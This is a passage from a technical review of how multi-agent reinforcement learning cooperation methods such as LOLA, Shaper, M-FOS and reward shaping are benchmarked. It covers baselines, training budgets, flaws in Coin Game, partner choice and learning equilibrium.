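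| Group of games | LOLA | Independent REINFORCE | Independent soft actor-critic | Fixed tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed interdependence | 30,950 | 30,938 | 65,364 | 33,066 |
| Trust | 41,160 | 41,160 | 65,496 | 44,762 |
| Collective action | 460,801 | 198,620 | 1,272,300 | 610,835 |
| Reciprocity | 78,460 | 75,890 | 122,285 | 110,098 |

REINFORCE is the simplest policy-gradient method, and soft actor-critic is a more elaborate one that rewards exploration. In the fixed-interdependence games, LOLA scored 12 points more than REINFORCE, 17,461 more than independent PPO (another standard algorithm), and 34,414 less than soft actor-critic. These gaps can't all be the effect of learning awareness, because the algorithms differ in many other ways. REINFORCE is probably the closest match to LOLA. In the trust games, though, the two have exactly the same average and standard deviation,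 to the last digit, which suggests either that LOLA's look-ahead did nothing there or that there is an error in the code or the table. Tit-for-tat, which doesn't learn, beat LOLA in all four groups.

Frozen hyperparameters make LOLA's results even harder to interpret. The developers took each algorithm's hyperparameters, such as its learning rate, from the original papers where they could, and allowed no tuning for individual games. This stops anyone from favouring one method with extra tuning, but it can leave a method with settings that don't suit the game. Independent PPO averaged 13,489 in the fixed-interdependence games, less than the 17,595 that random play earned. LOLA is especially vulnerable to poorly suited settings because, with a frozen step size, the relative strength of its shaping term changes with the scale of the rewards.

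Seven seeds may also be too few. In a game about a platform and its developers, extending the experiment to ten seeds lowered the average returns of four algorithms, including LOLA, by 59% to 93%, perhaps because some runs settle at much lower returns than others.

A more useful analysis would compare LOLA with REINFORCE in both private and cooperative mode. Returns in the two modes are on the same scale if the experimenter averages over agents, because the average of the agents' own payoffs equals the group's average payoff. The comparison would give a two-by-two table for each game, though the matching scores in the trust games need an explanation first.

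### Many rewards for one kind of learner

Guo and colleagues fill in the naive row of the grid more finely. They train independent PPO agents in nine environments and vary how much a co-player's reward counts relative to an agent's own, from zero (own payoff) to one (common reward). Cleanup did best at one half, as described earlier. Other games in SocialJax show different patterns:

| Game | Own payoff | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Common reward |
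|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| Harvest (open map) | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

In Coop Mining, players can dig iron alone or work together for more valuable gold, and a sharing ratio of 0.25 gives nearly all the benefit of sharing. The same ratio has almost no effect in Harvest. In Gift Refinement, where tokens gain value when one player gives them to another, every reduction in sharing lowers the return. A grid with a single "shaped reward" column could therefore make shaping look useless or decisive, depending on the weight the experimenter picked. The grid should include several weights, or one weight chosen by a rule fixed in advance.

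Guo and colleagues also test social value orientation at several target angles:

| Game | 0° ("individualistic") | 45° | 90° ("altruistic") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 11.8 | 160.4 | 162.5 |
| Harvest (open map) | 79.7 | 68.3 | 254.5 |
| Cleanup | 0.02 | 50.6 | 1,410.5 |
| Mushrooms | 5.9 | 291.6 | 400.9 |

A target of 0° penalises an agent whenever the others earn a positive share, so the 0° column is closer to a spiteful baseline than a selfish one. In Mushrooms, agents trained on their own payoffs scored 232, far above the 5.9 at 0°. Moving to 90° raises the return by 395 points from 0°, but by only 169 from own-payoff training. The researchers also chose the penalty strength at 90° and kept it for the other angles, which favours the altruistic end.

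No kind of shaping does best in every environment. The 90° target scores higher than a common reward in Cleanup (1,411 to 970) but lower in Gift Refinement (228 to 505). SocialJax also includes two algorithms with centralised training, but neither anticipates how other agents will learn. These results can therefore show how the reward affects ordinary learners, but not whether the same weights would suit learning-aware ones.

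### When the game and the learner both change

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) applied opponent shaping to large language models (LLMs). They trained two copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, to play repeated matrix games by naming a move in each round. In the baseline, both copies were naive learners. In the main condition, one copy was a shaper that used ShapeLLM, which adapts M-FOS and Shaper to language models.

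A trial had five episodes of 20 rounds. The naive learner updated its parameters after every episode. The shaper updated only after the whole trial, to maximise its total payoff across the five episodes. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, two naive learners ended in mutual defection, with a payoff of 1 each. When a shaper replaced one of them, it could steer the other into an outcome that favoured the shaper. Both conditions used the same game, so the difference in outcome comes from replacing one learner.

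Replacing a naive learner with a shaper changes the memory and the update schedule as well as the objective. The naive learner's prompt contains the rules and the last round's moves, and the shaper's prompt adds a running count of how often each outcome has occurred in the trial. The shaper also updates only once per trial. A naive learner with the same running count would show how much the extra memory contributes, and one that updated once per trial would show how much the slower schedule contributes.

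The paper's cooperative experiments use a Stag Hunt and a cooperative version of the prisoner's dilemma, and Garcia Segura and colleagues report that shaping improved coordination and collective welfare. Altering the dilemma's payoffs for the shaper makes the choice of baseline critical:

| | Ordinary payoffs | Altered payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| **Two naive learners** | A | B |
| **Shaper and naive learner** | C | D |

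Comparing D with B isolates the effect of the shaper in the altered game. Comparing D with A also includes the effect of the altered payoffs, which might make a selfish agent cooperate more even without shaping. So a baseline of two naive learners isolates shaping only if one of them has the shaper's altered payoffs. Even then, the difference between D and B may not hold in the ordinary dilemma, where the same shaping method leads to exploitation. An experimenter needs all four cells, each scored on the ordinary payoffs, to measure how much the altered payoffs change the effect of shaping.

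### Keeping the agents and changing the mechanism

A different design holds the agents constant and varies the mechanism that is supposed to make them cooperate. This is difficult with reinforcement learning, as Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, point out, because researchers have to build each agent for a particular mechanism and it is hard to define "the same" agent under another. An LLM can read the rules of any of them. The study therefore put the same six models through four social dilemmas, each in its original one-shot form and with each of four mechanisms:

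- **Repetition:** the same players meet again and remember earlier moves.
- **Reputation:** players change partners but can see a new partner's history.
- **Mediation:** players may let a third party choose their moves, under a plan that everyone knows in advance.
- **Contracts:** players may agree to payments that depend on what each of them does.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that if every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, each of the four mechanisms can make that outcome's payoffs achievable in equilibrium. In practice, the mechanisms differed greatly. The models always defected in the unmodified dilemmas. Contracts and mediation produced the most cooperation, while the cooperation that came from repetition fell sharply when partners varied. The researchers also simulated a population in which more successful models become more common. Cooperation rose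 under the mechanisms, so it wasn't limited to models that earned low payoffs.

Contracts resemble reward transfers, and repetition provides the future rounds that reciprocity needs. The result is some evidence that changing payoffs by agreement works better than relying on reciprocity, at least for these models. It is weaker evidence about reward shaping and opponent shaping, because no model was trained on a shaped reward or used a learning-aware update during the experiment.

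Using the same model also doesn't keep everything about the agent constant, because each mechanism has a different prompt. A description of contracts or mediators might suggest that cooperation is the expected answer. Most of the models' written reasoning appealed at least partly to self-interest, which is some evidence against this, but stated reasons may not reflect what caused a choice. A more direct check would be a sham mechanism, with a prompt that describes a mediator in similar language but states that it has no power to act. Any rise in cooperation over the unmodified game would then come from the wording.

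## Which baselines, training budgets and games does a fair test need?

A sham mediator is a kind of baseline that keeps everything except the part that is supposed to work. Trained agents need baselines too, because a method's high score may come from longer training, a better optimiser or a game that rewards some simpler skill. Each of these explanations needs its own check.

### Four baselines

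**A tuned naive learner** shows whether ordinary learning would have done as well. Any rival method needs tuning too. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) compared their reward-exchange method with inequity aversion. For inequity aversion, they used the strengths that had worked in Harvest and Cleanup, α = 5 for envy and β = 0.05 for guilt. As in the earlier example, guilt that weak doesn't remove the temptation to exploit. With the payoffs in their prisoner's dilemma (0, −1, −2 and −3), β must be above 1/3 to do so. Inequity aversion failed in this game, possibly because β was too low.

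A baseline that uses **the same network without the method** rules out a larger network or a longer memory as the cause of an improvement. In Khan and colleagues' "in the Matrix" experiments, Shaper did better than M-FOS with fewer parameters (21,896 versus 29,024), so a larger network can't explain the difference. The Good Shepherd, which resembles Shaper but has no memory, had only 3,892 parameters, so Shaper's lead over it could come from memory or from size. Testing a memoryless network with about 22,000 parameters would separate the two.

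**A common-reward learner** is a reference for joint welfare because its agents have no conflict of interest. It isn't an upper limit, though, since the best partly shared reward in Cleanup earned 184% of the common-reward return. A common reward makes it hard to tell which action earned the reward and lets an agent collect reward for the others' work, as Guo and colleagues point out. The best joint return that any method has reached is therefore a better yardstick.

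**Tit-for-tat** shows whether the game needs a learning method. It takes one line of code in a matrix game, but in a grid game the experimenter has to build it. For instance, the experimenter can train one policy on the common reward and another on the agent's own payoff, then have the agent switch to the selfish policy after the co-player defects.

Tit-for-tat can also serve as a standard for judging what agents have learned. Zhao and colleagues counted a run as having learned tit-for-tat if the agents earned more than 80% of the best possible average reward and cooperated with a probability below 0.65 after the other agent had defected. The second condition excludes agents that cooperate unconditionally. They acknowledge that the thresholds are somewhat arbitrary and also report the underlying probabilities.

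### The Shaper experiments

Khan and colleagues tested Shaper in Coin Game and in two "in the Matrix" games, one based on the prisoner's dilemma ("IPD in the Matrix") and one on matching pennies. In matching pennies, one player wins a point if both make the same choice and the other wins it if they differ, so the players gain nothing by cooperating. The maps were 8 × 8, much smaller than the 23 × 15 maps in the Melting Pot originals. After training, the researchers froze each agent and paired it with a new naive learner.

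The researchers used two naive baselines. In the co-trained baseline, two naive learners started from scratch together. For the pre-trained baseline, the researchers took a fully trained agent from such a pair, froze it, and trained a newcomer against it. An experienced agent may do well against a novice just by stopping it from learning, and the pre-trained baseline measures how much that helps.

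Each cell below gives the agent's average reward per episode, then its co-player's, over 100 seeds:

| Method | Coin Game | IPD in the Matrix | Matching pennies in the Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper | 4.63, −3.35 | 22.44, 21.49 | 0.14, −0.14 |
| M-FOS, evolution strategies | 3.13, 2.27 | 15.49, 23.88 | 0.11, −0.11 |
| M-FOS, reinforcement learning | 0.94, −0.23 | 7.42, 7.28 | 0.04, −0.04 |
| Good Shepherd | 5.44, −4.17 | 16.16, 24.35 | 0.00, 0.00 |
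| Pre-trained naive learner | 0.70, −0.30 | 6.33, 6.96 | −0.17, 0.17 |
| Co-trained naive learner | 0.47, 0.26 | 5.56, 5.56 | −0.10, 0.10 |

In IPD in the Matrix, Shaper and its co-player each earned more than three times as much reward as a pre-trained naive learner and the newcomer it played against. Pre-training alone added less than one point of reward. Shaper's gains lasted when the co-player went on learning for 1,000 episodes, with rewards of 21.94 and 22.40 for the two agents.

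Shaper's strategy was to collect nearly all the tokens early in a lifetime, especially the "defect" ones. The co-player was left with "cooperate" tokens, earned some reward from them, and learned to prefer them. The strategy probably depends on the size of the map, because one agent can clear an 8 × 8 grid but might not be able to clear the full-sized one.

**The optimiser accounts for much of the difference between methods.** M-FOS earned 7.42 per episode when trained with reinforcement learning (PPO) and 15.49 with evolution strategies. That gain of 8.07 is larger than Shaper's lead of 6.95 over the better version. Comparing Shaper trained with evolution strategies to M-FOS trained with PPO would have shown a lead of 15.02, more than half of it due to the optimiser. Comparing Shaper with a reward-shaping method trained with PPO would have the same problem. Running every method with both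 optimisers would solve it, but the study has no result for Shaper with reinforcement learning.

**The size of this effect is uncertain** because the paper's averages and medians give different estimates of it. By medians, the change of optimiser raised M-FOS only from 7.39 to 10.47, and Shaper's lead over the better version grew to 11.82. The average and median of the same data cannot differ by more than one standard deviation, but for M-FOS with evolution strategies they differ by 5.02, while the stated standard deviation is 1.28. Either the 1.28 is something else, such as a standard error, or the two tables come from different runs. Shaper ranks first in this game in both tables, so its rank is more certain than the size of any gap.

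The 100 seeds also seem to be 100 evaluations of a trained agent, not 100 training runs. Each method took about five days to train on eight GPUs, so 100 runs would have taken about 4,000 GPU-days per method. If so, the seeds show how results vary with the co-player, but give little evidence of whether a second training run would produce an equally good Shaper.

**The memory ablations** test whether an agent needs to remember history, which is what has happened in the current episode, and context, which is what happened in earlier episodes of the same lifetime. To test context, Khan and colleagues had the co-player stop learning after two episodes of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The best reply is then to stop shaping and exploit the co-player's now-fixed policy. Shaper averaged −0.8 per round, and a version whose memory reset after every episode averaged −1.25.

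In matching pennies with two-round episodes, resetting the memory reduced Shaper's score from 0.5 to 0. With 100-round episodes, both versions scored 0.5, because an agent could work out the co-player's current policy within a single episode. (The paper's table labels the reset version "without history", but the text makes clear that it lacks context.) A study that used only long episodes would have missed the benefit of context.

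The last ablation tested averaging an agent's memory over the parallel games from which its co-player learns. Averaging helped M-FOS learn faster in the repeated prisoner's dilemma but made no significant difference in the other cases, including for Shaper.

### Counting the training budget

A naive learner does all its learning while playing with its test partner, whereas a Shaper agent learns beforehand on simulated partners and keeps its parameters fixed during the test. A comparison should report the preparation and test budgets separately, because a single figure for "training steps" hides this difference.

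**Environment steps** are the simplest measure of training budget. In IPD in the Matrix, one lifetime was 500 episodes of 128 steps, or 64,000 steps. Shaper trained for 1,000 generations of 1,000 candidates each. If each candidate plays one lifetime per generation, the total is a million lifetimes, or 64 billion steps. The true number may be up to 50 times higher, because the co-players learned from batches of 50 parallel games.

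Whether this is expensive depends on how often the trained agent will be used. Its cost per partner is

preparation steps / number of partners + steps in one lifetime

With one partner, preparation costs a million times as much as the lifetime itself. With a million partners, the two cost the same.

A fair test should count **co-player updates** separately, because a shaping method learns from watching others learn. Shaper's million lifetimes contain 500 million rounds of co-player updates. These only add computation in a simulator, but outside one, every update would be to someone else's agent, whose owner may not want it to train with a shaping agent.

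Some methods also simulate play inside each update. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with full memory, one POLA update took 200 "outer steps", each with three sets of 2,000 simulated games of 50 rounds, for a total of 60 million simulated rounds. Zhao and colleagues plotted progress against outer steps rather than whole updates, which is fair to LOLA. They add that counting simulated games instead would stretch POLA's curve by a factor of 1.5, because LOLA needs two sets per step, but would not change their conclusions.

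A **compute** budget includes computation that step counts leave out, such as calculating second derivatives and training larger networks. But running time depends heavily on software. Guo and colleagues report that a billion steps of Coin Game take less than three hours in SocialJax, compared with about 150 or 1,300 hours in Melting Pot 2.0, depending on the training library. Running times are therefore comparable only when all methods use the same simulator and hardware.

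**Tuning trials** are the easiest part of a training budget to leave out. Zhao and colleagues set a good example by tuning the baseline, LOLA, at least as hard as their own method, POLA. In each of their two larger games, they tried eight values of the learning rate that LOLA assumes for its partner, and they say they did not tune POLA extensively in the first of these games. Lu and colleagues reported the better of two optimisers for each pairing, which gave M-FOS two attempts where its rivals had one.

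When tuning Shaper, M-FOS and the Good Shepherd, Khan and colleagues varied the co-player's learning rate and discount factor as well as the network size and number of candidates. If the co-player's settings were tuned separately for each method, some methods would face easier co-players than others. The paper lists one set of co-player settings per game, so the final comparison probably used the same co-player throughout, though one chosen with shaping methods in mind. An experimenter should fix the co-player before tuning anything else.

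There are two reasonable ways to set training budgets. Training every method until it stops improving, as Khan and colleagues did, shows how well each can eventually perform. Giving every method the same total number of steps, including those used for tuning, shows which performs best on that budget. With a total equal to Shaper's 64 billion steps, a reward-shaping method could be trained 64 times for a billion steps each, enough to try 12 weights with five seeds each. A single run with one weight would leave most of that budget unused.

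### What is wrong with Coin Game?

Coin Game appears in more of these studies than any other grid game, and researchers have found several faults in it.

In the code for the original LOLA experiments, the red player always won the coin when both players reached it together. Zhao and colleagues say that bugs like this make the original results irreproducible. Blue gains nothing by racing red for a coin, which could change how often the players take each other's coins under any method. The bug affects the LOLA figures quoted earlier, 80% own-colour coins with access to the partner's parameters and 60% without. Both figures came from the same experiments, so the gap between them is probably more reliable than either figure alone.

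LOLA did badly in the corrected game. It soon learned to defect against a player that always took the nearest coin, and its training then became unstable. But Zhao and colleagues also used a newer variant of LOLA, shorter episodes and a larger network, so this result doesn't show how much the tie rule mattered. Rerunning the old code with only that rule changed would measure its effect.

Khan and colleagues found that an experienced agent could collect every coin before a new co-player reached any. The co-player then got no reward to learn from, and the agent's high score did not come from shaping the co-player's learning. They fixed this by centring each player's view on itself. New co-players then learned to collect about as many coins as the experienced agents.

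The Good Shepherd has no memory, yet it scored 5.44 in Coin Game, while Shaper scored 4.63. The current positions in Coin Game often reveal what has just happened, so an agent can punish a defection without remembering it. For example, if both players and a coin are on the same square, the players almost certainly went for the same coin and a new one appeared beneath them. The only other way to reach that position is by chance at the start of an episode, with a probability of 0.12%. Khan and colleagues conclude that Coin Game is unsuitable for testing behaviour that extends over many steps. It can still show whether a changed reward makes agents leave each other's coins alone.

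**Incompatible versions.** Papers that use the same name often use different rules:

| Study | Coins on the grid | Steps per episode | If both reach a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | One | 50 | Both collect it |
| Khan and colleagues | One of each colour | 16 | Both collect it |
| Altmann and colleagues | One | 150 | Random order decides |

These differences make it risky to copy scores from one paper into another. Altmann and colleagues did this for LOLA and POLA because rerunning them would have taken too much computation. They plotted those scores beside new results from a game with a different tie rule and episodes three times as long as POLA's. Copied scores are useful as background but can't support a ranking. Before comparing methods, experimenters should check that their own code reproduces each method's published result in the original version of the game. A 2026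 tournament described later includes this check.

### When is it fair to leave a baseline out?

Lu and colleagues left two learning-aware methods out of their Coin Game experiments: Meta-MAPG, which learns a good starting policy by looking ahead over several updates, and a later version of LOLA. They excluded both because the methods had failed in other researchers' earlier work on a simplified version of the game in which the players shared a fully cooperative reward.

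This reasoning works if the simplified game demands nothing that the full game doesn't. For example, a method that can't learn to collect coins will fail in both. But a shared reward makes it harder for an agent to tell which of its actions led to the reward, and it removes the conflict these methods are designed to handle. Failure in the simplified game is therefore weak evidence that a method would fail in the full game. LOLA's poor results in the corrected Coin Game suggest that the guess was right for LOLA, but those results came out after the M-FOS paper.

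A stronger reason to leave a method out is that it can't run under the test's conditions. Zhao and colleagues omitted M-FOS because it was concurrent work with no published code. Even then, an experimenter can sometimes build a substitute. In the matrix games, Lu and colleagues needed lifetimes of 100 updates, but Meta-MAPG could handle only seven, so they wrote a similar method that used exact gradients and could handle all 100. This gave M-FOS a harder test than leaving Meta-MAPG out would have.

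Whatever the reason, the omission limits the conclusion. A paper that skips a method can't claim to have beaten it.

### Checking that the game is a social dilemma

The plots of cooperators' and defectors' earnings described earlier are called Schelling diagrams. For a matrix game, such a diagram follows directly from the payoffs. Souly and colleagues use a Stag Hunt in which a hunt succeeds if at least half the players join. Hunting costs 3 points, and a successful hunt pays every player, hunter or not, 6 points times the share of players who hunted. With five players, the two lines of the diagram are:

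| Co-players who hunt | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Payoff for hunting** | −3 | −3 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 3 |
| **Payoff for staying out** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Guo and colleagues list the conditions for a social dilemma. Players must score more when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects or when they cooperate alone. They must also score more by defecting than by cooperating when few others cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or in both cases. This game meets all the conditions, and each player gets 3 points if everyone hunts and none if nobody does.

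The diagram also shows that the name is misleading. In a two-player Stag Hunt, no player gains by leaving a joint hunt, but here a player who leaves a hunt of five gains 1.8 points. A player gains from hunting only if their decision makes the hunt succeed, so the cooperative equilibria have exactly three hunters and two free riders. A method that gets all five players to hunt has therefore solved a harder problem than an ordinary Stag Hunt.

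For their grid games, Guo and colleagues trained the cooperators on the common reward and the defectors on their own payoffs, and averaged the results over 30 episodes. In Cleanup, apples grew only if at least three players cleaned. In the open version of Harvest, a single defector did severe damage by eating the last apples of each patch, but it took more than one defector to do severe damage when the map had two separate rooms.

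Such a diagram is reliable only if the policies used to draw it play well. Other known agents play Cleanup better than common-reward agents do, so the cooperators' line may be too low there. Defectors that have failed to learn can also make a game look like a dilemma, as the selfish agents did in Externality Mushrooms.

For a comparison with reward shaping, it helps to draw the diagram twice, once with the original payoffs to see whether the game is a dilemma, and once with the training rewards to see whether it still is after shaping. If the cooperators' line is higher everywhere in the second diagram, shaping has removed the dilemma.

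### Varying the payoffs, the horizon and the number of players

Multiplying every payoff in a matrix game by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, doesn't change the game's equilibria. If a method stops working after such a change, one of its settings must have depended on the size of the payoffs.

Altmann and colleagues made this test with several methods in which agents reward or penalise one another. One of them, MATE, has agents exchange tokens of a fixed value x. With both players using it, mutual cooperation pays each of them 2x extra, and an exploiter loses x to its victim. Writing T for the exploiter's original payoff, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for being exploited, cooperation is always the better move if

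x ≥ max(P − S, (T − R)/3)

With payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3, x must be at least 1, the value the researchers used. Scaling the payoffs up therefore puts MATE below its threshold. Doubling them, for example, raises the minimum x to 2.

Their own method, DRIVE, uses no fixed value. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. A neighbour replies with the difference between its own average reward and that report, and this difference moves from one agent's training reward to the other's. In the prisoner's dilemma, this swaps the rewards of the exploiter and the exploited, so cooperation becomes the better move at any reward scale. However, DRIVE depends on honest participation, because a defector that sends no report keeps its full payoff.

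One study ran each method 20 times in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in Coin Game with two and four players, and in a 12-player Harvest. In one condition the payoffs grew steadily during training to five times their original size, and in another they shrank to about 2% of it. Neither change affected DRIVE much. MATE cooperated much less in nearly every case, sometimes less than naive learners. LIO performed about as well in four-player Coin Game but got worse elsewhere.

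Two features of this experiment are worth copying. The researchers measured cooperation by behaviour, such as the share of own-colour coins, because a total of rescaled rewards would be meaningless. They also normalised every learner's returns to the same average and spread, which makes an ordinary policy gradient insensitive to reward scale. A drop in cooperation is then more likely to come from the incentives than from a learning rate that no longer suits the reward scale.

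The study doesn't show that all its baselines are sensitive to scale. Inequity aversion's penalties grow in proportion to the payoffs, so rescaling everyone's payoffs together shouldn't affect it, and it did no better at the original scale. The charts show LOLA and POLA as unaffected by the changes, but the study didn't run them under changing rewards. It bases that claim on the normalisation argument. Running LOLA under changing rewards would be a real test of this argument, because LOLA's shaping term is a product of two slopes.

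**The strength of the dilemma** can matter even more than the scale. Zhao and colleagues varied it with a factor f. Each player receives f/2 for every player who cooperates and pays 1 to cooperate, so the game is a dilemma when f is between 1 and 2, and cooperation gets easier as f rises. An f of 4/3 gives the usual prisoner's dilemma on a different scale. The table shows how likely agents were to go on cooperating after a round of mutual cooperation, averaged over 20 runs:

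| f | LOLA, simple table | LOLA, neural network | POLA, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| 1.33 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.99 |
| 1.4 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 1.6 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

With neural networks, LOLA and POLA do about equally well on this measure at f = 1.6, but only one of them works at f = 1.25, so a paper that tested only at 1.6 would have missed the difference. The weight that reward shaping needs to remove a dilemma also depends on the payoffs, so a single payoff matrix can favour either family of methods by accident.

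**The horizon** should vary for a similar reason. Resetting Shaper's memory ruined its performance in two-round episodes but did no harm in 100-round ones. Long episodes give every agent time to reciprocate, which narrows the gap between methods that remember earlier episodes and methods that don't.

**The number of players** changes both the incentives and the difficulty of learning, so a two-player result is weak evidence about a game with twelve. Souly and colleagues tested one Shaper or LOLA agent among naive learners in four games with three, four and five players, using five seeds. Shaper improved joint welfare more than LOLA in most games, but the advantage of both over naive learning shrank as the number of players grew. Shaper had the most trouble in games where a majority had to cooperate.

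Adding players can make a game easier. In one Tragedy of the Commons game, at least three players must cooperate, whether there are four or five in total. If each player chooses at random, three or more cooperate 31% of the time with four players and 50% of the time with five, so agents that explore at random find the good outcome more easily in the larger group. To separate the effect of group size from that of the number of cooperators required, an experimenter has to vary one while holding the other fixed.

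## With which partners should a method be tested?

A strongly prosocial agent does well with a copy of itself, but a selfish partner learns to exploit it. In Chicken, LOLA beats naive learners but usually crashes when it meets another LOLA agent. A researcher who tests each method only with copies of itself will therefore overrate the prosocial agent, and one who tests only against naive learners will overrate LOLA.

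### Six kinds of partner

| Partner | What the test measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Copies trained together | Whether users of the method can cooperate | Conventions that only this pair shares |
| Copies trained separately | Whether different runs learn compatible behaviour | Behaviour towards other methods |
| Naive learners | Whether the agent steers, helps or exploits a simple learner | Conflict between two shapers |
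| Other methods | What happens if owners choose differently | Methods outside the test |
| Fixed strategies | Whether the agent replies sensibly to known behaviour | Shaping, because the partner never learns |
| A trained exploiter | How much a selfish partner can extract | Weaknesses the exploiter didn't find |

Testing separately trained copies together takes little compute because it needs no further training. Ten runs of a two-player game produce ten pairs that trained together. Matching each run's first player with the second player of every other run gives 90 more pairs, but these aren't independent because they all come from the same ten runs.

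Fixed strategies make results easy to interpret. A partner that always cooperates shows whether an agent exploits it, and one that always defects shows whether the agent protects itself. A fixed strategy can also represent a broken agent. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (Shah and Marden, 2026) studies a learning rule for agents that see only their own actions and payoffs. An agent usually repeats its action while its payoff stays the same, and usually starts choosing at random when the payoff changes. In a broad class of games, a group that follows this rule eventually spends nearly all its time at the outcome with the highest total payoff. But if one agent always acts at random, it keeps changing the others' payoffs, and in the long run they act at random too.

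To train an exploiter, the experimenter freezes a trained agent and trains a new one against it to maximise the new agent's payoff. Weis and colleagues did this in the experiment that produced extortion. Exploitability is the exploiter's payoff minus what a stated reference strategy earns against the same agent. Take the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and tit-for-tat as the reference strategy. Against an unconditional cooperator, an exploiter earns 5 and tit-for-tat earns 3, so the cooperator's exploitability is 2. Against tit-for-tat, a patient exploiter can earn at most 3, so the exploitability is 0. A measured value is only a lower bound, because a poorly trained exploiter may miss a weakness. It is also little guide to the exploitability of an agent that keeps learning, which might stop the exploitation.

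### The adoption test

Owners choose methods for their agents, so a comparison should show whether anyone would want to abandon a method that everyone else uses. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) points out that research on learning in games has paid relatively little attention to this. An experimenter can test it in four steps:

1. Train a group in which every agent uses method A, and record each agent's original payoff.
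2. Train the group again with one agent using method B and everything else unchanged.
3. Record how much the switcher gained or lost, and how much the others did.
4. Exchange A and B and repeat.

The table below applies the test to three idealised methods in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The selfish agent is a naive learner, the prosocial agent always cooperates, and the reciprocal agent plays tit-for-tat. A selfish agent that cooperates with probability q in every round averages 1 + 3q − q² against tit-for-tat. This rises all the way to q = 1, so the agent learns to cooperate. The payoffs are those per round after learning, with the agent's own first:

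| Agent | Selfish co-player | Prosocial co-player | Reciprocal co-player |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Selfish** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |
| **Prosocial** | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| **Reciprocal** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

The prosocial and reciprocal methods tie at 3 in self-play but differ in the adoption test. If one of two prosocial agents becomes selfish, it gains 2 points and the other loses 3, but the same switch in a reciprocal pair changes neither payoff. Reciprocity can also spread from a selfish pair, because the first agent to adopt it raises both payoffs from 1 to 3, whereas the first to become prosocial loses its only point. The reciprocal pair is still not completely secure, because one agent can become prosocial without losing points, and the other can then gain by becoming selfish.

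Lu and colleagues' results for the repeated prisoner's dilemma allow the same test with real methods. Two LOLA agents averaged −1.09 each. Switching one to M-FOS would raise its payoff to −0.73 and cut the other's to −2.09. The other agent's owner would then want to switch too, and both agents would average −1.01, slightly better than the original −1.09.

The same kind of temptation leads to a worse result in the tandem game. In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, Hutter (2020) paired LOLA and SOS agents in every combination, with 100 runs each. Two SOS agents earned more than two LOLA agents, as Letcher and colleagues had intended. But an agent earned more by using LOLA than SOS, whichever of the two its partner used. Owners choosing between these methods therefore face a prisoner's dilemma. A self-play table would rank SOS first, but selfish owners would still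 choose LOLA.

Passing the adoption test doesn't guarantee a good outcome for the group. Hutter also studied one-shot games where agents could predict each other's moves, and treated the step size that LOLA or SOS expects of its co-player as a choice made by the agent's owner. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 40, 30, 10 and 0, expecting a step three times the real one was close to the best choice, whatever value the rival used. Two agents with this setting earned nearly 30 each. The same setting was also the best choice in a game of Chicken with payoffs 40, 30, 0 and −30, but two agents using it averaged only about 20, which is what naive learners get. When agents used the simplified first-order formulas from the original papers and expected very large steps, both often drove straight ahead, the worst outcome for each.

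The experimenter has to say when the switch happens. The test compares learning algorithms if the switcher uses method B from the start of training, and finished policies if it replaces a trained agent. In the second case, the result depends on whether the other agents go on learning. The full test also requires many runs. Seven methods give seven uniform groups and 42 groups with one switcher, so ten runs of each take 490 runs per game. A symmetric two-player game needs only 280, because each mixed pair covers the switch from either method to the other.

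### Learning equilibrium

The adoption test is a practical version of an older idea. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004), in *Efficient learning equilibrium*, treat the choice of a learning algorithm as a move in a game between designers. Two algorithms π and ρ form a **learning equilibrium** if

U₁(M, π′, ρ) ≤ U₁(M, π, ρ) and U₂(M, π, ρ′) ≤ U₂(M, π, ρ)

for all alternative algorithms π′ and ρ′ and every game M in a given class, where U is an agent's long-run average payoff. The agents don't know at the outset which game they are playing. An experiment can try only some alternatives in some games, so it can show that two algorithms are not in learning equilibrium but can't prove that they are.

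An efficient learning equilibrium must also quickly reach the payoffs of a Nash equilibrium and make deviation unprofitable. Brafman and Tennenholtz construct one for players who can see each other's actions and payoffs. The players first try every combination of actions, then compute a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game and play it from then on. If one player deviates, the other holds down that player's payoff for the rest of the game.

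In the prisoner's dilemma, the one-shot equilibrium is mutual defection, so this construction makes both players defect for ever. Stability therefore doesn't imply cooperation. Brafman and Tennenholtz also construct a version that maximises the total payoff, using side payments similar to the reward transfers described earlier. Clifton and Riché (2020), in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, likewise look for learning algorithms that are in equilibrium and maximise some measure of total welfare.

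Hidden payoffs can rule out an efficient learning equilibrium altogether. Brafman and Tennenholtz show this with two games in which player 1 picks the row and gets exactly the same payoffs:

| | Game 1, left | Game 1, right | Game 2, left | Game 2, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 6, 0 | 0, 100 | 6, 9 | 0, 1 |
| **Down** | 5, −100 | 1, 500 | 5, 11 | 1, 10 |

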